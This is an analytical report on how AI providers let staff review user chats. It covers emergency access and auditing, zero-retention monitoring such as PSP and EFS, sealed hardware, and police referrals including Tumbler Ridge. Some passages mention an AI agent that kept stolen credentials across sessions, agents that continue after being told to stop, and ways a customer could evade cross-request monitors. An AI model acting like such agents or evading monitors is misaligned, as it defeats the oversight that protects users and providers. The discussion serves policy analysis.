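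Access Transparency doesn't cover Anthropic's consumer plans, its chat product for large organisations, or companies that offer Claude to their own users. A bank that sends contracts to Claude can therefore get a record of each view, but not a consumer such as the woman with the missing bank card. Although these records help protect a company's secrets, they may expose an employee's secrets to the company. An employer that receives them can match a message's identification number with its own logs and find out whose message a safety reviewer opened.

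OpenAI has published less about its procedure. Its staff may also review the conversation around a flagged message and the user's behaviour over time, but its moderation page does not mention access levels or approvals.

### Asking the customer first

Some cloud companies let customers approve staff access to their data in advance. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox or Google Cloud's Access Approval, an engineer who wants to see the data, usually to fix a fault, has to wait until the customer agrees.

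This makes sense when the customer has reported the fault and wants someone to fix it. It works poorly for safety reviews because the customer may be under suspicion. The man threatening his ex-wife would refuse, and the request would alert him. Asking might work better for someone in distress. A provider could ask the man with the dog whether he would like a person to look at his recent conversations. If he agreed, the reviewer wouldn't have to override his privacy, but if he refused or didn't answer, the provider would still have to decide whether to look anyway.

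Access logs on cloud services may also be off when a customer needs them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI doesn't record access to data by default, so customers have to turn those logs on for each project. A company that discovers this after a suspected leak may have no record of who read what.

### How hospitals used emergency access

Hospitals let staff override the usual limits on access to records and rely on checks afterwards. They can't restrict access to people with advance permission because, as the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains, care is often unpredictable, and in a crisis a clinician's need for information outweighs privacy.

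The override can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse wasn't feasible because the log was enormous and many entries gave only a standard or uninformative reason. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and around 45% of the system's users had done so. Both papers may describe the same hospital data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

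In Australia, patients can restrict access to their files in My Health Record, the national record system, but clinicians can override the restriction in an emergency. The privacy regulator expects clinicians to need this rarely, according to OAIC's *My Health Record emergency access function*. But a national audit found that monthly use rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that staff used the function as intended only 8.2% of the time, as quoted in PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*.

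The patient's record had a restriction on it in only 8.2% of cases. The rest had nothing to override, so many of these uses were probably mistakes or habit, and the figure doesn't mean that 92% of the users were snooping.

Avant's *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?* explains that the agency running the system receives an automatic notification of each use. The agency asked the clinics and hospitals involved to account for every case, but the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, found that some never replied. Some of the replies it did receive suggested that staff might have broken the law. According to Government News, the agency hadn't reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator by the time of the 2019 audit.

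A provider could set a deadline for explanations and suspend the access of any reviewer who misses it. *Top privacy tips for healthcare providers*, from Australia's regulator, the OAIC, recommends a simpler version for individual practices, which is to check their logs regularly and ask each person who used emergency access why they did so.

### Auditing every review

Large hospitals log far more accesses to patient records than people can check by hand. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre report that the University of Michigan Health System logged over 4 million accesses in one week. Hospitals commonly investigated accesses only after a complaint, or monitored the records of famous patients.

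Fabbri and LeFevre proposed software that looks for an innocent reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor. The software could explain more than 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026). At that rate, about 240,000 of the 4 million weekly accesses would still need an explanation.

An AI provider should find it easier than a hospital to spot staff access that may be improper. A doctor may open a record because of something a colleague said in the corridor, and no computer will have a record of that reason. Nearly every conversation a safety reviewer opens should have a flag, report or request attached, so software can list the ones that don't.

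Auditors also have fewer cases to check. In the earlier invented example, about 13,000 cases a week reach reviewers after two stages of screening. If reviewers need the named account in one case out of ten, they will open 1,300 accounts a week. At half an hour per case, 17 full-time auditors could check every one.

But that is nearly 200 requests a day, too many for an emergency procedure. An approver who sees that many will probably start approving them automatically. If the provider makes approval harder, reviewers may stop asking and decide the case of the man with the dog from his letter alone.

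Rostad and Edsberg suggest a better response, which is to adjust ordinary access. When hospital staff gave informative reasons for using the exception, those reasons helped identify needs that ordinary access should have met. If a provider's reviewers keep asking for recent history in self-harm cases, the provider could include two weeks of history, without the user's name, in the ordinary review of those cases and keep break-glass access for older conversations and the user's identity. More reviewers would see some history, but fewer would have a reason to open the whole account.

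### Staff who look out of curiosity

Employees sometimes open records that have nothing to do with their work. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large medical centre who did this during a seven-month period. The centre emailed about half of them a warning on the night of the access. Only 2% of the employees who got the email did it again, compared with 40% of those who got no email.

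The trial took place at only one centre and could count only the violations that its monitoring system detected. One of the researchers also worked for Protenus, which sells such systems. Still, the difference is very large, and an email costs almost nothing. The result suggests that many people stop once they know someone has noticed. An audit a year later would not have this effect.

The employees who weren't warned committed 326 repeat violations, and 313 of them involved the same patient as the employee's first. An employee repeatedly opening one person's record is therefore an obvious pattern to look for. Anthropic can presumably do this in its own log. Its customers can see repeated views of one user's messages, but not whether the same employee made them, because the entries never identify individual employees. Giving each employee a code number would let customers see the pattern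 without learning anyone's name.

A determined employee could also create a pretext for reading someone's conversations. For example, he might anonymously report his former girlfriend's account and then pick up the case himself. To prevent this, the provider could assign cases at random and stop reviewers from searching for accounts by name. It could also limit how many accounts each reviewer opens in a day.

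Contractors add to the problem, because the provider may know less about them and have less control over where they work. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, but the text can still identify someone. A contractor who lives in the same town as a user might recognise them from the events described in the chat.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends secure rooms, monitored sessions, and limits on the duration and volume of access for people who inspect a company's most sensitive technical information. The same measures could make it harder for a contractor to copy private conversations, though they can't stop a contractor from remembering what they read about someone they know.

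### Finding the cases to open

A break-glass procedure does not identify cases that need review, because it begins only after someone has a reason to look. If no classifier flags the woman's message about her bank card and nobody reports a concern, no employee opens her account. The provider's access log would correctly show that no employee had misused her data.

In the invented screening example, better approvals or logs would not help identify any of the 131 dangerous people the software misses, because their cases never reach a reviewer.

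Letting staff browse freely wouldn't help much either. If reviewers opened 10,000 of the 1.2 billion accounts at random each week, they would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 1,200. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 15 of the 10,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but staff would also have read the private conversations of more than 9,900 other people.

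Outside reports can supply some of the missing triggers. The man's sister might contact the provider after receiving a strange letter, or an ex-wife might report a threat her former husband made in person. To act on either report, someone at the provider must be able to find the account from a name or email address. Reviewers don't need that ability for their ordinary work, so the provider could restrict it to a separate team that handles outside reports and cannot open the conversations.

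## Monitoring customers whose data may not be kept

A break-glass review requires a saved record, which usually doesn't exist under zero data retention (ZDR). Banks, hospitals and law firms negotiate this term so that another company doesn't store their secrets. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether a provider can safely offer ZDR with its most capable models. Both then built systems to monitor conversations that their staff do not read.

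### What screening misses under ZDR

Under ZDR, a classifier can still score each request as it arrives, and the provider can block the request or flag the account before discarding the text. Anthropic keeps the classifier results of ZDR customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. After a month, Anthropic might know that an account had four high scores for hacking, but have no text to show whether they came from a criminal or a company testing its own defences.

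Language models don't remember earlier requests, so if the provider stores nothing, the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. A classifier that reads the full request could therefore detect that a man is growing surer, over many messages, that his neighbours are poisoning him. But it could not connect a woman's questions about a bank card, a broken wrist and a shelter if she asked each one in a separate conversation.

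Providers mostly worry about attackers who exploit this gap. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an ordinary IT department. Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

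The customer may also be the victim. Criminals steal companies' login details and use their accounts, and a provider can hardly notice this without comparing today's traffic with last week's. An agent may also continue a task after its user has told it to stop.

### The dispute over retention

From 9 June 2026, organisations that wanted to use Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had to let their prompts and the models' answers be retained for 30 days. They could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for Anthropic's older models. Customers using the new models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud also had to accept retention, but the data stayed with the cloud company.

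Many customers found this difficult, especially in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds a supplier trusted with sensitive data must tell all its own customers and update its contracts. Rules also limit who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and companies wanted their own cleared staff to do any review.

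In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

The following week, OpenAI declined to do the same. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), dated 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its developer terms now cite one.

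On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had worked out with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses.

That title is an overstatement, because 30-day retention was still the default in late November for all of Anthropic's most capable models, including the newly released Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could have ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal business applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by 24 November.

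The temporary arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's argument. In August Anthropic called retention essential, but from September it let some customers use the same models without retention. Anthropic could reply that it chooses these customers, and that a large bank's internal use is less risky than open access. That reply seems fair, but it means some of the protection comes from knowing who the customer is.

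### Where the text goes and who gets the alert

With PSP, the customer's text normally goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's software examines related requests together. If it finds a risk, it sends the customer a full alert and sends OpenAI a safety signal containing only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it appeals, choose which records to show OpenAI.

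EFS analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations itself. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, this means the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

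| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who investigates | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day default | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own key | Flagged text, through approved reviewers | Anthropic | No route in the retention terms |
| Anthropic, EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | No conversation text | Customer | No route in the announcement |
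| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | Customer | Category and severity | Customer | Customer chooses what to share |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | Customer, according to the August preview | Category and severity | Customer | Customer chooses what to share |

The EFS row assumes that the customer has turned on storage in its own account, customer-held keys and fully automated review. These are separate options, so a company could presumably store its own data and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged text.

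Under either system, "zero retention" now means only that the provider keeps nothing. The text stays in the customer's account for as long as it is needed for monitoring. An employee who asks the office assistant about leaving a violent husband may have less reason to fear that a stranger at Anthropic will read the conversation, but more reason to fear that a colleague in IT will.

Customers cannot always choose between OpenAI's arrangements, because OpenAI may withdraw a customer's access to a model with ZDR by written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI instead keeps the text in encrypted logs, which its staff may not read unless the law requires it. In August OpenAI said its staff would not have the keys to these logs. If so, a legally required review would presumably need the customer's help.

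Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests from at least two of its API services. Keeping only some requests could hide harm that builds up slowly. If nothing flagged the woman's message about the bank card, OpenAI would keep it only if it was in the sample. Otherwise, a later search might have nothing to connect to her question about the wrist.

Even under ZDR or PSP, OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that its classifier flags as suspected child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review it. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. This exception doesn't cover written threats or confessions, but it shows that a provider can make narrow exceptions to its confidentiality promises. Keeping staff from seeing an explicit threat to kill a named person is therefore a choice. It may be the right one, given how many harmless conversations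 staff would otherwise have to read.

### Sealing the text while the model works

ZDR governs what happens after the model has answered. While the model is working, the text is normally readable on the provider's computers, and an engineer with enough access could copy it. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference, which is meant to prevent this, with a small group of business customers. In *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, Faisal (2026) says that prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, which OpenAI's own engineers should be unable to look into. OpenAI has given no date for a general release.

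The isolated hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE). Before a hospital sends patient notes to a TEE, the hospital's software can check what is running there through remote attestation. The chip produces a statement containing fingerprints of the software and settings the TEE started with, and signs the statement with a key rooted in the hardware. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprints with those of the program it expected. If both checks pass, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Recent graphics processors, which do most of a model's calculations, can be part of the TEE too.

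*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the suspicion that an organisation is running a different program from the one it claims to run. Attestation can settle that question, but it cannot establish that the program is a good one. If the approved program forwards every prompt to the provider, the hospital will still receive valid proof that it is connected to the approved program. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to read the code.

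The checks add fairly little time. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that ran a small Llama model on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system's own additions took less than 10% of the H100's computing time, though this excludes any slowdown from the sealed hardware itself.

According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users of these clouds still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system, among others. The monitoring system matters most for oversight because it is designed to read users' text and give the provider information about it.

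In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because each new version of the monitor has a new fingerprint. If OpenAI can install one without asking, customers have to trust it not to install a version that leaks data. If every customer has to inspect and approve the change first, a detector for a new kind of attack may arrive weeks late.

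OpenAI and Anthropic are still some way from a design in which they cannot see customers' data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), describes them as moving towards such a design from a promise not to look. Private Inference is an early trial without a published price. PSP and EFS limit what staff can see, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, and neither company said in its announcement that this step runs inside attested hardware. Without attestation, customers still rely on the provider to keep its engineers away from the monitor.

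### Recording everything that leaves

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) proposes CORDE ("Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement"), a research design that would let users inspect every item that leaves a sealed system. By default, a user's text and anything derived from it stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Before sending any of it to the provider or a third party, the system must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. The log runs in a second TEE, and the first sends nothing until it receives confirmation that the entry is permanent.

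A dishonest provider could try to hide embarrassing entries by writing them in one log and showing the user another. Both logs could pass attestation, since both would run the approved software. CORDE therefore gives each log a secret key that never leaves its hardware. Before sending any text, the user checks which log the assistant is tied to. Signatures made with that log's key later prove that the records the user receives come from the same log.

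The recording costs little. In a test in which agents often called outside services, it added 0.44% to the time a task took.

CORDE would help people who are wrongly flagged if it were applied to safety signals. Suppose a classifier marks a novelist's chapter as a violent threat. The log would show that the system had sent "violence, high" to the provider's safety team, and why. At present, the novelist would probably never learn about a flag that a reviewer dismissed.

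But the man threatening his ex-wife would see the same entry. CORDE returns every recorded disclosure whenever the user asks, so it does not allow the delayed notice that a break-glass review sometimes needs. To withhold a dangerous notice for three months, a provider would have to change the design and explain to all other users why their logs might also be incomplete.

CORDE also can't stop a provider from hiding extra information in a signal, for example by recording a scrambled message that only the provider can decode. It assumes that a provider wouldn't risk this, because the strange entry would stay in the log, where someone could question it. That is reasonable if users look at their logs. CORDE also excludes any processing that combines several people's data, so it doesn't support comparing accounts in the way that would connect two pupils planning an attack.

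### Whether a provider can oversee what it cannot read

Tetali argues that this kind of infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy. He is probably right if the alternative is plain ZDR. A bank that would never let OpenAI keep its conversations may accept a program that searches them for stolen passwords, and some monitoring across requests is better than none. The infrastructure compares much less favourably with letting the provider open flagged conversations.

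EFS is best suited to cases where a dishonest employee works at an honest company. Suppose a bank clerk uses Claude to break into the bank's customer database. The alert goes to the bank's security team, which knows whether anyone authorised the work and can take away the clerk's laptop that afternoon. An Anthropic reviewer would know less and could do little more than close the account.

If the company was set up to commit fraud, the alert would tell the wrongdoers that something they did had attracted attention, and they could try again differently. Anthropic's eligibility checks should exclude crude front companies, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems presumably still apply. OpenAI has an advantage here because it receives its own signal and can suspend the firm without the firm's cooperation.

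As a fallback, OpenAI also has an arrangement called Safety Retention, which lets it keep and read flagged content when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and a criminal who receives such a letter is likely to stop using the account or move elsewhere. By then, OpenAI may also be unable to access the conversations that raised the suspicion.

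A group could also spread its activity over accounts with several companies. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. If the group has an account on each cloud and a third directly with Anthropic, each company may see only part of the pattern.

#### Alarms that nobody at the provider can check

Suppose 10,000 companies use a system like PSP, and 10 of them are planning cyberattacks. In a month, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented; neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's gives an error rate. The provider receives about 109 signals, all marked "cyberattack, high", and about 100 are false. If the provider could read the text, it would settle most of the cases within days. Without the text, it can suspend all 109 companies, ignore all the signals, or ask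 each company for an explanation.

Asking customers to hand over their conversations may not identify the attackers. A law firm may refuse because its conversations contain clients' secrets. If all 9 attackers and 30 of the 100 innocent companies refuse, only 23% of those refusing are attackers. An attacker could also agree and send edited records. The provider could detect such edits by keeping a digital fingerprint of each conversation, which wouldn't reveal the text.

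#### Signals too short to settle a case

A signal with 20 categories and 4 levels of severity can take only 80 values. A provider can use it to choose which team should handle a case, but often needs more information to decide the case. If a man writes that nobody will have to worry about him after Sunday, the signal might be "self-harm, moderate" whether he is planning to die or moving to a flat that doesn't allow his dog.

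A longer signal would help. A model inside the sealed system could search the customer's history, find a lease and add "probably moving house" to the signal. Reviewers could probably close many cases on that basis. But the provider would be relying on the model's judgement, and if the model had mistaken a friend's lease for the customer's, no reviewer could find out.

#### Harms that nobody has thought of

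Fixed categories also limit the monitor to harms that someone has already identified. Clio helped Anthropic find gaps in its classifiers. But EFS customers' text is not available for training classifiers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review it, as Pogorelec reports. If the monitor misses a new kind of attack, Anthropic may not learn of it until a victim reports it.

A provider can also learn from other customers' conversations. Anthropic still stores consumer chats and may use flagged ones to improve its safety models, which can then screen business customers too. The banks' privacy therefore depends partly on ordinary users having less of it. A provider that gave every customer the same privacy as the banks would lose this source of examples and have to rely on invented conversations, volunteers and complaints.

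The claim that a provider can oversee text it cannot read is plausible for a known pattern that leaves many traces, such as someone using stolen passwords. It is much weaker for rare harms, where a person usually has to read the text to know what happened.

### Consumer chats

None of these systems covers consumer chats, where most individual-scale harm probably arises. OpenAI's ZDR and PSP exclude the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios, and EFS is for organisations. Anthropic's June rule did not affect consumers because the company already kept their conversations. Private Inference is also for businesses at present, although the employee leading the work called the trial a step towards "private intelligence for everyone", according to Faisal. For now, the woman's messages about the bank card stay on the provider's computers, where staff with a good enough reason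 can read them.

Apps that other companies build on these models fall in between. For example, a small firm might use an API to run a companion chatbot for lonely people. If OpenAI grants it ZDR, the firm becomes responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's rules. With PSP, it would also have to investigate the alerts, though it might have only three employees and no clinician. Anthropic currently limits its temporary ZDR mainly to customers' internal applications, which should exclude such a chatbot.

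Even a well-staffed firm might receive no alert about the woman. OpenAI and Anthropic give examples of their cross-request monitoring that concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen credentials and runaway agents. Her three messages also span more than a month, so a 30-day window would never contain them all.

EFS sends its alerts to the customer, which for a business can mean a security team. Consumers have no security team, so if these designs were extended to them, the alerts would go to the user or to whoever controls the account. In the woman's case, that might be her partner.

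A sealed system could do more for someone who is suicidal. It could recognise the danger, give the number of a crisis line and, if the user agreed, release the conversation to a person. It could also alert a Trusted Contact, since that message contains no details of the chat. At present, a reviewer at OpenAI reads the case before the message goes out. In the earlier screening example, about 40% of flags were false, and without a reviewer many of those flags could lead to frightening messages to friends.

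The man waiting outside his ex-wife's office would not agree, and the provider could give the police only a category and a severity.

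## Telling police, families and courts

A provider may be able to read the messages of a man waiting outside his ex-wife's office, but it still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. It must disclose some other material because a statute requires it to file a report or a court orders it to hand over the record.

### Three routes out of the company

AI providers decide whether to refer a conversation to the police. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects email and private messages, a company may voluntarily give the government a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) use the Act as a benchmark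 but leave open whether it covers chatbots.

Cheon and colleagues explain that once a company knows it holds apparent child sexual abuse material, US law requires it to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards the information to the police. The duty applies whether or not a child is in immediate danger.

Investigators can also compel a company to hand over records. They typically use a subpoena for a user's name, email address and payment details, and a search warrant for the conversations. In an emergency, the police can ask without either, but OpenAI then decides whether to provide the records.

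The table combines the figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with the referral count reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

| Route | What sets it off | Who decides | OpenAI's latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | OpenAI | Over 200, July–September 2026 |
| Required report | Apparent child sexual abuse material | The law | 126,597, January–June 2026 |
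| Demand for account details | A subpoena or similar | Court or agency | 620 requests, January–June 2026 |
| Demand for conversations | A search warrant or similar | Court | 146 requests, January–June 2026 |
| Emergency request | Danger of death or serious injury | Police ask, OpenAI decides | 28 requests, January–June 2026 |

OpenAI sends roughly 300 times as many child-safety reports as police referrals. This is partly because software can match known images, while a police referral requires a judgment about whether an attack is coming.

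Government requests to OpenAI for account details have nearly tripled, to 224 in the second half of 2025, and requests for conversations have nearly doubled, to 75. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75 requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. It did not explain the other nine, which may have been weak or may have concerned accounts it couldn't find. These totals exclude US national security demands, which the company is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 for that half-year).

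The referral figure is the hardest to interpret. "Over 200" referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these details. Outsiders cannot tell whether 15 a week is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals involved real danger, and how many attackers OpenAI's staff had reviewed before the attack but decided not to report.

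### Tumbler Ridge

There has been at least one such attacker. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

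On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which it then passed to the police. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary did not say when the attacker opened the second account or what she wrote there.

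OpenAI had begun to change its criteria several months before O'Leary wrote. It had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing, and it had stopped expecting a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

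The software flagged the account and people read the chats, so a better classifier or wider staff access would not have helped. The failure was in the threshold for a referral and in what happened after the ban.

The attack came about eight months after the review, so it wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's published rule still requires an imminent risk, yet the company now says it would have referred this account. "Imminent" must therefore cover someone who seems likely to attack at an unknown time. That may be a sensible rule, but users would not guess this meaning from the wording.

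The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, and no one else took over. Staff could have set a date to look for new accounts, or tried to reach a parent. The attacker was 18 in February, so she may have been 17 when OpenAI banned her. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That alert didn't exist in June 2025, and it still wouldn't reach the parents of a teenager who hadn't linked an account.

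Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have had to locate the user, take the report seriously, and find a lawful way to intervene. What the reviewers saw is also disputed. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's version unless the planning came later or on the second account. O'Leary was writing for a company with a great deal to lose. The full chats could settle the disagreement.

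Courts may get to see the conversations. Seven families were already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California when 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, announced suits in September. This brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

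### The Florida arrest

In Florida, a provider did tell the police. According to the arrest report, a 30-year-old woman wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that her statements were so severe that they went to a human review team, which alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

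*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The sheriff told a local station that the woman said she used AI like a "diary".

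Anthropic had not publicly confirmed any of this when the story spread in early October. The description of its monitoring comes from the investigators, who may have simplified or misunderstood it. Anthropic's published privacy policy allows it to share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The policy does not specify how serious, likely or imminent the harm must be.

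If the arrest report is accurate, the referral was easy to justify, because the woman named a target, wrote that she would act immediately, and then mentioned a new weapon. It is harder to decide whether the state should punish her for the messages. Some threat laws are written for threats that reached, or could reach, another person, but a woman who thinks of her messages as a diary may not expect anyone to read them.

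### Other referrals that have become public

On 24 November 2026 a man in South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. On 2 December officers searched his flat for explosives while a tactical unit stood by, and found nothing. He told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and they closed the investigation on the spot (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*). The police were still considering whether he could be charged over a threat made only to a chatbot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) called the visit a raid.

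In August a Claude user in San Francisco claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He later said he was joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of local reporting.

After a ChatGPT user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the case to local police in Palm Beach County, Florida. The police identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages since the relationship ended. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*.

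The Palm Beach case is the closest real case to that of the man waiting for his ex-wife, and the best public evidence that a referral can uncover harm to one person. OpenAI acted on the chats, and the police found the anonymous messages to the ex-girlfriend only afterwards. The reports on the San Francisco and South Korea cases describe nothing comparable outside the conversation. But five or six cases that reached the news cannot show how often referrals are right, because an arrest or a tactical unit is more newsworthy than an officer who knocks and leaves.

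Some of these referrals were slow for emergencies. Eight days passed between the Korean man's message and the search. The San Francisco user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If either man had meant to act that evening, the referral would have come too late to stop him. The delay in South Korea came after Anthropic's report, which went through the FBI and the national police before local officers traced the man's internet address. Direct contacts in each country, like those O'Leary promised Canada, could shorten such delays.

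#### How much to hand over

The American Prospect reports that Anthropic, citing an internal policy, refused to show police in San Francisco the actual messages. In Brazil, OpenAI's report led police to hold a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days over alleged plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

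If a company gives police only a summary of a conversation, it protects the user's other secrets, but officers cannot tell from the summary whether a threat was a joke or a plan. An excerpt can also mislead them, because what looks like a confession may be the user's answer to a question the assistant asked as part of a story. A fair compromise would be for the company to send the threatening messages with the exchanges around them, and for police to need a warrant for everything else.

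Showing the text matters even more when the provider is also the supposed victim. Two of the three Anthropic referrals described here concerned threats to Anthropic itself. According to The American Prospect, the company told The Wall Street Journal that it follows people it finds worrying over time through a "person-of-interest process". That kind of follow-up was missing in Tumbler Ridge, but it means that a company monitors people the police may never have charged and decides by itself when to stop.

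### A test for when a referral is justified

Cheon and colleagues look for a rule in contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, each setting in which people share information has its own expectations, and passing the information on in a way that violates them breaches privacy. For example, a woman expects her doctor to tell a radiologist about her broken wrist, but not to tell her partner.

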